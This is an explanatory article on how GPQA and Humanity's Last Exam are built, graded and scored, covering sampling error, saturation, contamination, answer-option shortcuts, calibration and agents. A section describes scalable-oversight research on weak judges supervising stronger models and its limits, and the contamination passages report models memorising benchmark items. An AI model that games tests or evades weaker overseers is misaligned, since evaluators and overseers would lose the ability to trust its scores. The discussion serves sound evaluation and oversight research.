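# Question-answering benchmarks for scientific reasoning: what GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam measure, and what they leave unmeasured about agents

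## What is a question-answering benchmark, and how does an agent differ from a model that answers questions?

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to score AI models by the share they answer correctly. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and reply with text. Two of the best-known benchmarks for scientific reasoning are GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 harder questions from many academic subjects. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers tend to treat them as a measure of how good the model is at science. Many of the same models now also work as agents, which run programs, read files and carry out multi-step tasks, including parts of research. It is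 much less clear what a benchmark score implies about that work.

### Items and grading

An item is one question together with its reference answer, which the benchmark's makers count as correct. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) includes a short item about bromine (Br2). The model must choose whether bromine at standard temperature and pressure is (A) a colorless gas, (B) a red-brown volatile liquid, (C) a colorless volatile liquid or (D) a yellow metallic solid. The reference answer is B, and a model earns the point only if it picks B.

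The bromine question is closed-ended, which means it has one short, checkable answer. The model picks that answer from a list in a multiple-choice item, and has to produce the value or phrase itself in an exact-match item. Both formats are attractive because a computer can grade thousands of replies cheaply, without an expert. But the decision to automate grading pushes test makers towards abilities that a machine can score easily, which may differ from the ones they care about, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

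Grading multiple-choice answers is mostly simple. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) did not need a written reply. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as its next piece of text and took the most likely letter as its answer. Current models usually write out their reasoning first, so the grading program has to find the letter in a long reply, and the reply's format can affect the score. On GPQA Diamond, a subset made up of GPQA's 198 hardest questions, the research group Epoch AI gives no point unless the reply contains the word "Answer" followed by a colon and a letter. A model that gets the chemistry right but doesn't follow this instruction can score below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

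Exact-match answers are harder to grade, because "0.5", "1/2" and "one half" are the same answer written as different strings. Evaluators therefore often use a second model to compare answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to compare each reply with the reference answer and accept equivalent forms, such as a decimal for a fraction. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, describes a similar "Equality Checker LLM" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The grader decides only whether two short answers match and is not asked to check the science, so a correct reply is marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong. Grading models also make mistakes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes them as flexible but non-deterministic and advises calibrating them against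 human graders. Grading mistakes are probably a minor source of error for short answers.

### Accuracy and its sampling error

Accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right. A model with 178 correct answers out of 198 has an accuracy of about 90%. How much of that is luck? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of similar questions. Another draw would have produced a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of the difference:

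SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

Here s is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. For an accuracy of 90% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 86% to 94%.

Suppose a second model scores 88%. The two-point gap amounts to four questions. The second model's standard error is 2.3 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 2.3²), or about 3.1 points, so two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about half the time. Because both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question and computing the standard error from those differences, which gives a more precise comparison. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls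 to about 2.2 points, which is still more than the lead. A lead of four or five points would start to be evidence that one model is better.

Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on models whose developers had already published a score. It got 84.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a published 86.4%, and 51.3% for Mistral Large, against a published 48.6%. The standard errors were 2.6 and 2.7 points, so neither gap is much reason to suspect the developer.

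The formula relies on the central limit theorem, an approximation that improves as the number of items grows. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and GPQA Diamond, with 198, is about at that boundary. For a model that answers all 198 correctly, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty.

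NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the fixed set varies only because a model answers inconsistently from one run to the next, so the error bars are narrower. Two models can therefore differ reliably on those 198 questions without differing reliably on the wider population. Claims about scientific ability require accuracy on the wider population. Experts wrote GPQA's questions and the benchmark's makers filtered them, rather than drawing them at random from a larger pool, and a standard error can't show whether the resulting set is representative of science.

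### Saturation, contamination and held-out questions

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks, measuring saturation by the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. It placed 29 of the 60 in its two most saturated categories. Larger tests were less saturated. Older ones were somewhat more saturated, but the trend with age alone was not statistically significant.

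The figure of 29 depends a good deal on how the standard error is computed. Akhtar and colleagues computed it as if a test of n items had only √n, so a 198-item test counts as 14 items. By that rule, a test on which the top five models range from 83% to 90% is already highly saturated. When they used the full item count, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category out of the five. The order therefore seems more useful than the total. Saturation is not always a problem, since it may mean that models have mastered what the test measures.

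Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data, so that its score partly reflects recall. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens: web scrapers pick up the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials repeat its questions, training sets of questions and answers include similar material, and some developers add the benchmark items on purpose.

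*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much recall can raise a model's accuracy. Singh built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options, and made the right option depend on a private fact that reasoning could not recover. He then trained one copy of each model on the facts for half of the tasks and another copy on the facts for the rest, so that every task had an exposed and an unexposed result. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks left the gain almost unchanged, which suggests that paraphrasing a leaked benchmark would do little to fix it. The study used two fairly small models and artificial tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a leading model on GPQA.

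There is also direct evidence that GPQA questions have leaked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a question and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same benchmark, including their options and correct answers, and reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main set this way. The other three models reproduced none of it. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of the leaked items unaided. However, the test catches only word-for-word copies, so it cannot rule out leaks in the other three models.

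The standard defence is to keep some questions private. If a model does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones, its developer has probably trained on the public set or tuned the model towards it. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of HLE questions for this check. Privacy does little to prevent saturation, however. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones. They had only four private benchmarks, but the result makes sense, because models can still get better at answering questions they haven't memorised.

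### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

Benchmarks have been replaced largely because of saturation, meaning that leading models came to score near the maximum. Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in 2020, with 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, which students had collected from practice exams and other free sources online. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, against an estimated 89.8% for experts. By early 2025 leading models scored above 90%. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) also cites an earlier finding that step-by-step reasoning did not improve models' scores on MMLU, which suggests that the questions mostly test knowledge. GPQA raised the difficulty with questions that skilled non-experts mostly get wrong even with access to the web, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) then cited the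 scores above 90% on MMLU as the reason for a harder test, which excluded questions that the leading models of the time could answer. Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond and the full HLE as legacy tests. Its main index still includes a selection of 1,000 HLE questions, at 10% of the total weight, but gives 70% to tests in which the model uses tools.

### What makes a model an agent

An agent is a model run in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and chooses its next action. The software around the model, called the harness, first sends it the task, instructions and a list of tools, such as a program runner or a web browser. The model replies with an action. The harness carries out that action in the environment, which may be a folder of files, a database or a simulated laboratory, and returns the result, such as a measurement or an error message. The model reads the result along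 with the record so far and picks another action, until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit. Anthropic stresses that a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together, so the same model can do better or worse with a different harness.

The bromine item shows the difference. The question gives the substance, the conditions and four descriptions to choose from, and the model answers once. Suppose instead that an agent in a simulated laboratory must identify the contents of an unlabeled vial using a hot plate and a few instruments. If it starts by heating the open vial, the bromine boils away at 59 °C and leaves nothing to measure, whereas checking the color and density first would provide good evidence and preserve the sample. Every model that takes the test works from the same text, but an agent's later information depends on its earlier choices, so two agents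 with the same task may soon have different evidence.

Errors therefore carry forward. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each of twenty steps right, independently of the others, it would complete all twenty in 36% of runs (0.95 to the twentieth power). Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so their success rate may be much higher, but high accuracy on single steps does not guarantee a finished task. Grading also changes, because the evaluator has to check what the agent did as well as what it reported. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the evaluator has to look in the database for the reservation.

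When evaluators let a model search the web or run code while it answers an HLE question, the model is an agent by the definition above, but someone else has still chosen the question, supplied the relevant facts and written down the one right answer. Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on HLE would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

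## How was GPQA built, and what does a high score on it show?

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, consists of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and seven colleagues released it in late 2023. "Google-proof" means a capable person from outside the field should not be able to find the answer by searching the web. Rein's team checked this by having such people try.

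### How experts wrote and filtered the questions

A specialist wrote each question, its answer options and the reference answer. Two other specialists in the same field answered it independently and criticised it. Then three skilled people from outside the field tried to answer it with unrestricted web access. These outsiders spent over 30 minutes per question on average, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a later study that used the benchmark.

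The following made-up question is easier than most in GPQA, but it shows the kind its makers wanted. A solution contains a protein and a drug, each at a total concentration of 2 micromolar. One drug molecule binds to one protein molecule, with a dissociation constant of 2 micromolar. What share of the protein is bound to the drug at equilibrium: (A) 33%, (B) 38%, (C) 50% or (D) 62%?

A web search quickly turns up the textbook formula, which divides the drug concentration by the sum of the drug concentration and the dissociation constant, giving 2/(2 + 2), or 50%. This is wrong because the formula uses the concentration of free drug, and some of the 2 micromolar is already bound. If x is the concentration of bound pairs, then (2 − x)² = 2x, so x is about 0.76 micromolar and the right answer is 38%. A biochemist knows to check for this, but someone from another field can spend half an hour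 on the right web pages and still choose C.

Experts who held a PhD in the field or were working towards one got 65% of the 448 questions right, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. The outsiders got 34%, only nine points better than random guessing.

Experts scored 65%, which is low for a test whose answers came from experts and leaves some doubt about the reference answers. The Diamond subset is meant to reduce that doubt. *GPQA Diamond*, a page by the evaluation company Vals AI, describes the subset as the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and at most one of the three outsiders got right. Most published "GPQA" scores are for this subset.

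Only three outsiders try each question, so requiring that at most one of them answer correctly is a fairly rough filter. If all three guess at random, a question has an 84% chance of meeting this requirement. But if each has a 50% chance of working out the answer, the question still meets it half the time. Diamond therefore probably includes some questions that a determined outsider can answer.

The rule also means the human scores don't apply to Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65% and 34% as the human scores on the 198 questions, but *Sanity Checks* reports them for the full set. The makers dropped the questions the original experts missed, so those experts are right on every Diamond question. The outsiders cannot average more than one in three under the same rule. A fair baseline would need experts who had no part in the selection. They would probably score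 above 65%, in which case the usual comparison exaggerates how much better models do than specialists.

### Why the makers wanted outsiders to fail

GPQA's makers mainly wanted material for research on scalable oversight, not a way to rank models. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Samuel Bowman later co-authored GPQA. Rein also named scalable oversight when an interviewer asked what had convinced him that existing evaluations were inadequate, according to The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*.

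A person supervising a model that is better at chemistry than they are can't easily tell its correct answers from its confident mistakes. To test a remedy, researchers need questions that the supervisor can't answer but somebody else can. In a GPQA experiment, an outsider to the field plays the supervisor, and the reference answer shows whether the outsider ended up believing the right thing. If outsiders score 34% alone and 55% with some form of help from a model, the help has closed about two-thirds of the gap to the experts. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks, quotes the hope, stated in the GPQA paper, that such experiments would help people "reliably get truthful information from AI systems that surpass human capabilities".

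Bowman and colleagues had already run an experiment of this kind on other questions. People who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did unaided. Later studies replaced the human supervisor with a weaker model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared debate, in which two strong models argue for different answers before a weaker judge, with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. On closed-ended questions, debate made the judges more accurate than consultancy did. But for the two judges considered most informative in the study, debate brought little or no improvement over answering alone.

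*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate for a narrower task, labelling a stronger model's answers as right or wrong for use in training. It also cites an earlier result that every oversight method tested in a set of games worked less often as the overseen system grew stronger. So the problem that motivated GPQA remains unsolved. High scores arguably make the benchmark more useful for studying that problem, because the gap in knowledge between a model and a non-expert supervisor is much larger when the model is right 95% of the time than when it is right 39% of the time.

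### Scores from 2023 to 2026

GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. The table shows how some of the stronger models have scored on Diamond since then. The scores up to July 2025 come from Epoch AI, the two for Gemini from Vals AI, and the last from Artificial Analysis. The three evaluators use somewhat different settings, so gaps of a point or two between rows mean little.

| Model | Released | Score on GPQA Diamond |
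|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 49% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 60% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 96% |

Scores rose 14 points in the 13 months to August 2024 and then 38 points in the next 11. The faster rise coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Vals AI tested several models with and without this extended reasoning. Grok 4 Fast scored 85% with it and 62% without, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75% with it and 67% without. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77% with reasoning on and 82% with it off, but it was probably reasoning either way, since it used about 6,300 tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per question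 in both modes. On MMLU, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning reportedly didn't help. GPQA scores therefore seem to reflect reasoning as well as recall.

The way an evaluator runs the test can also change the score substantially. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of three points. Vals AI reports 59% for the latest version of the same model. Epoch AI attributes the discrepancy to differences in settings but could not identify them, because evaluators often don't publish the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The ten-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's results is as large as some of the differences between model generations in the table.

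As of late 2026, the benchmark is saturated. On Vals AI's list, last updated on September 1, 26 models score above 90%. The top five are within 1.5 points of each other, or three questions, which is less than the standard error of 1.7 points at a score of 94%. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 both score 93.4%, although Fable costs about 13 times as much per token. Fable may well be worth the extra money for other work, but GPQA scores don't show whether it is.

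Vals AI has archived GPQA and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis also treats it as a legacy test, and the science part of its main index now consists of 70 research workflows that a model carries out in a computer terminal and 40 hard problems in research-level physics. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) goes further and calls this whole type of benchmark obsolete, meaning text-only tasks with easily graded output that human experts can do within several hours, and do better than AI. It argues that new tests will have to give up at least one of these features, for example by using images, much longer tasks or problems that no human has solved.

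GPQA lasted longer than most benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that tests meant to stay hard for years are now saturated in months, whereas GPQA remained informative for about two years. It is also still useful for measuring weaker models. Models on Vals AI's list range from 27% to 95%, and a developer of small models can learn something from a rise from 50% to 65%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* still lists Diamond among the 59 benchmarks behind Epoch AI's overall capabilities index.

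### The falling price of a given score

Once many models can reach a score, the price of reaching it becomes more interesting than the score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI the lowest price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond at different dates. In January 2025, the cheapest option was an OpenAI model that cost about $0.30 a question. They call the model o3, but the release date fits the smaller o3-mini, which scores 75.5% on Vals AI's list. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

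The price fell faster in that example than in the general trend. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, Roodman and Bye found that the price of a fixed score fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which would compound to about 47-fold over 18 months. They also found that prices fall fastest, about 75-fold a year, just after the first model reaches a score, and more slowly later. The GPQA example covers that early period.

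The cost of running Luna also depends heavily on the score a buyer wants. In Vals AI's runs, it scored 91.7% using nearly 10,000 tokens per question. At its listed price of $1.20 per million output tokens, that costs about a cent per question, roughly 30 times as much as the 75% result. The cheaper result presumably came from letting the model reason very little.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline using a different method. He collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality, estimated from benchmark scores. The adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. The two results are compatible because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest route to a fixed score, while many buyers have moved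 to models that think longer and do more.

Contamination is a bigger problem for any price tied to a benchmark score. When Zhu left out benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, which is large compared with 0.73. At least one developer's model has memorised a good part of GPQA. If later models have seen more of the questions than earlier ones, scoring 75% in 2026 takes less ability than it did in 2025, and some of the measured fall in price is not real.

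### What four options give away

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of GPQA's questions and guesses blindly on the rest, getting a quarter of those right. Its score is then s = k + (1 − k)/4, which rearranges to

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

This correction lowers GPT-4's score from 39% to 19%, the experts' from 65% to 53% and the outsiders' from 34% to 12%. It hardly changes the highest scores, lowering 96% to 95%.

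However, multiple-choice options raise scores by more than blind guessing would, because partial knowledge is often enough to eliminate some of them. In the drug-binding item, anyone who realises that binding uses up free drug knows that the answer must be below 50%. They can then rule out C and D and guess between A and B without solving an equation. In *HARP* (2024), a benchmark of competition mathematics, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 64.2% of the problems right without options and about 80% with five options. Blind guessing on the problems it missed would have raised its score only to 71%. It got about 44% of those problems right, as if it had been choosing between two or three options instead of five.

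Answer options also help a model catch its mistakes. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that models typically first solve a multiple-choice question as if it had no options, then try again or check the options one by one if their result isn't listed. On the binding item, an algebra error might give 44%, which would be the final answer without options but prompts another attempt when no option matches it.

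A model can sometimes find the right answer without seeing the question. In the binding item, 38% and 62% add up to 100%, which suggests that one is the share asked for and the other its complement. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tests for this by giving a reasoning model only the options and telling it to use any strategy. Chandak and colleagues instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. GPQA's makers took explicit measures against such shortcuts. The makers of SuperGPQA, a larger successor written with help from language models, had less success, and Qwen3-4B scored 34% there against a chance level of 10%. These figures show how much information the options contain, but not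 that a model relies on it when it can also see the question.

Chandak and colleagues checked this most directly by removing the answer options from GPQA Diamond. Many questions make no sense without their options ("which of the following..."), and others have several defensible answers, so two human annotators first picked out the 126 that were specific enough and had a single right answer. The models then wrote their own answers, and another model compared these with the reference answers. Accuracy dropped by more than 20% across the models tested, and the best scored 60%. Blind guessing on the remaining questions would add only ten points to a score of 60%, so the options were probably also helping in ways other than guessing.

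This drop seems unlikely to come from bad grading, in which the second model rejected correct answers that were oddly phrased. The researchers graded 800 responses by hand for each of GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and recent models agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. On a set of mathematics problems, where software can check answers exactly, they used Scott's π to measure how well each grading method agreed with the software. Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. A small grading model with access to the reference answer scored 0.97, while multiple choice scored 0.26. In 85% of its errors, multiple choice gave credit to a model that could not produce the answer itself.

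Removing the answer options also changed how the models ranked on GPQA Diamond. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft's WizardLM fell a long way, while several of OpenAI's models moved up. Someone who used the multiple-choice scores to choose a model for open questions might have chosen the wrong one.

All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the 60% is surely out of date as a measure of what the best models can do. Shortcuts also cannot explain much of a score of 96%. Even a model that could always narrow the choice to two options would have to know 92% of the answers outright to score that high. Unless it has memorised the questions, a model that scores 96% can solve nearly all of a set of short specialist problems that most skilled outsiders cannot solve with a search engine, provided that somebody has written each problem down and put the right answer among four options.

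## How was Humanity's Last Exam built, and how do models score on it now?

The makers of HLE wanted questions that the best AI models couldn't answer, whereas GPQA's makers wanted ones that skilled outsiders couldn't answer. HLE was a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director and the lead author of MMLU, had the idea after a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought that existing tests such as MMLU were too easy. The organisers collected questions in the autumn of 2024, published the first results in January 2025 and settled on 2,500 public questions that April. A journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), appeared in Nature.

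### Contributors, prizes and types of question

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They competed for a $500,000 prize pool, which paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Phan and colleagues asked for original questions with a single precise answer that experts would accept and that a web search would not turn up. Each contributor also had to supply a worked solution.

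One published sample question is about a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the body, embedded in the sheet of tendon that attaches a tail muscle. The model must give the number of paired tendons this bone supports, which is hard to work out by reasoning without some knowledge of bird anatomy. Another sample requires translating an inscription in Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone. Many of the mathematics questions instead require a long derivation and few obscure facts.

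The hummingbird question is an exact-match item, as are 76% of the questions on the test. The other 24% are multiple-choice questions with at least five options. About 14% of all questions include an image the model needs to understand. Exact-match items are harder to guess than multiple-choice ones, but a model can still guess correctly when the answer is probably a small whole number.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, physics for 9%, the humanities and social sciences for 9%, chemistry for 7% and engineering for 4%, with 9% in other subjects. Physics, chemistry, biology and medicine together make up only 27% of the test, so an overall HLE score isn't mainly a science score.

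### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Before a person reviewed a draft question, the organisers' software tested it on several of the strongest models of the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every draft, and two more OpenAI models attempted those without images. An exact-match question advanced to human review only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could advance if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

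The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Contributors could revise a question and try again, so one question could account for several attempts, and the difference between the two figures is not the number of questions the models solved. The organisers encouraged contributors to revise a question, for example by adding answer options, when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

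The 13,000 questions then went to reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields, whom Scale AI found through Outlier, its platform for expert contractors. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, which its author could use to improve it. In the second round, organisers and expert reviewers chose from the highest-rated questions, ending up with 2,700 public questions and a private set of similar quality and difficulty.

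After the release, the organisers offered rewards for finding mistakes and removed the errors that people had correctly flagged by March 21, 2025. They also looked for questions that were easy to answer by searching the web. If a model got a question right with search and wrong without it, a person checked the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find. The organisers replaced some of the removed questions from a backup pool, which brought the public set to 2,500. Phan and colleagues report that models scored about the same on the new version as on the old one.

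The search check used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Perplexity's Sonar models, so it could catch only questions whose answers those systems could find in early 2025. Current agents can run many searches and read whole papers, so they could probably find the answers to some of the remaining questions.

### Selection by failure

HLE's difficulty check can let through questions that a model sometimes answers correctly, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. If a model solves a question one time in five, it fails a single check 80% of the time, and the question usually stays in. The model may well solve it later without having improved, which matters when reading any HLE score.

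Suppose experts write 1,000 draft questions and the organisers try each one once on a single model. They keep the questions the model gets wrong, then test the same model on them again.

| Model's chance of solving the question | Drafts | Kept after the check | Solved in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 20% | 300 | 240 | 48 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 18 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 760 | 66 |

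The model would score 24% on average on the original drafts, but it scores about 9% on the 760 that were kept. Both figures are correct, but the second depends heavily on how the questions were chosen, so it doesn't mean that the model can answer only 9% of the hard questions that experts come up with.

Using several models makes the check stricter. If six models each have a one-in-five chance of solving a question, independently, all six fail and the question passes 26% of the time. Repeated attempts make the check looser. A contributor who tries up to five wordings of that question has a 78% chance that one will pass, assuming that rewording doesn't change the odds.

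Phan and colleagues write that the low scores at launch are "partially by design", and they attribute the few correct answers to noise in the models' output. They chose to keep questions that a model sometimes solves, rather than test every question repeatedly to find and remove them. They also warn that small improvements near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

The launch results fit this account. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. If all the multiple-choice questions had five options, guessing on those and leaving the rest blank would score 4.8% on average. GPT-4o scored lower, presumably because the check had removed many of the multiple-choice questions it could answer.

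The check also makes some early comparisons unfair. The organisers selected questions that o1 had failed, but they did not use DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini in the check. Those two scored 8.5% and 13.4% on the questions without images. DeepSeek-R1's half-point lead over o1 is almost no evidence that it is the better model, since the margin of error is about a point and the selection put o1 at a disadvantage. The selection may also explain part of o3-mini's larger lead.

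Keeping only questions that models failed probably also made early progress look faster. If o1 could solve a question one time in five, a slightly better model might solve it most of the time. The test contains many such questions, as well as some that were far beyond any model in 2024. Audits have also found a substantial number of questions with wrong reference answers, which pass the check easily because a model that answers them correctly counts as having failed.

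Low scores on HLE therefore never meant the same thing as low scores on GPQA, which could be compared with the scores of experts and outsiders. Phan and colleagues give no human score for HLE. It isn't obvious how they could have measured one, since no single person could answer questions on both hummingbird tendons and Palmyrene, and a team of specialists would need hundreds of members.

### Measuring overconfidence

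HLE also measures whether models know when they are likely to be wrong. Each model gives an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A well-calibrated model that reports 70% confidence on a large group of questions gets about 70% of them right. Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and HLE uses a version called root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (a_b − c_b)² )

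To calculate it, the evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups, normally of 100. For each group b, n_b is the number of answers, a_b is the share that are right and c_b is the average confidence. N is the total number of answers, and Σ is the sum over all groups. Because the formula squares the gap between a_b and c_b, a few large gaps can count for more than many small ones.

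Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on 2,000 questions and gets 8% of them right. On the other 500 it reports 50% confidence and gets 4% right. The gaps are 82 and 46 percentage points, so its calibration error is √(0.8 × 0.82² + 0.2 × 0.46²), or about 76%. The models at launch performed roughly like this. They got nearly every question wrong but usually reported high confidence, and their calibration errors ranged from 73% for DeepSeek-R1 to 89% for GPT-4o, with o1 at 83%.

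Phan and colleagues take these errors as strong evidence that the models confabulate, or make up answers and present them as fact. The models were probably overconfident, but choosing questions that models had failed inflates their measured overconfidence.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reports 70% confidence on each of 1,000 draft questions and gets 700 right. The check removes those 700 and keeps the 300 it got wrong. If the model repeats its answers on the final test, it scores 0% with 70% confidence, so its measured calibration error is 70% even though it was perfectly calibrated on the full set of drafts.

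The choice of questions can't fully explain these results, because models that played no part in the check also did badly. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, scored 11.5% with a calibration error of 71%. Newer models may make many of the same mistakes as those in the check, so it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from the choice of questions.

### Scores without tools, 2025 to 2026

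The table shows some of the stronger models on the makers' leaderboard, where models answer without search or other tools. Calibration error tends to fall as accuracy rises, even if a model's reported confidence stays at 100%, so the last column gives the approximate error of a model with the same accuracy that always reported 100% confidence.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
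|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| o1 | 2024 | 8.0% | 83% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | June 2025 | 21.6% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 37.5% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2026 | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |

By November 24, 2026, the top score had reached 54.8%. Luck on borderline questions can explain some of o1's 8%, but not a rise of 47 points in under two years. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the best score on their leaderboard was still below 40% then.

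HLE separates models better than GPQA Diamond does because it has 2,500 questions rather than 198. For a model that scores near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about two points on HLE and about seven on GPQA Diamond. The leaderboard ranks one model above another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. Under this strict rule, the top model is alone in first place, and the next five, with scores from 44.3% to 46.5%, share second.

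Calibration has improved much less consistently than accuracy. Calibration error fell by 21 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it would have fallen by about 25 if both models had claimed to be certain of every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets more than half of the questions wrong, and its stated confidence does very little to help a user tell which ones. Another model on the Phan and colleagues leaderboard has almost the same accuracy, 46.5%, but a calibration error of only 20%. Better calibration is therefore possible at this level of accuracy, but it doesn't automatically follow as models answer more questions correctly.

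Some of the rise in accuracy could also come from contamination, because the questions and answers have been public since early 2025. The private set exists to test for this, but the makers do not publish any model's score on it, so outsiders can't compare scores on the two sets and must largely trust the public ones.

### What search tools add

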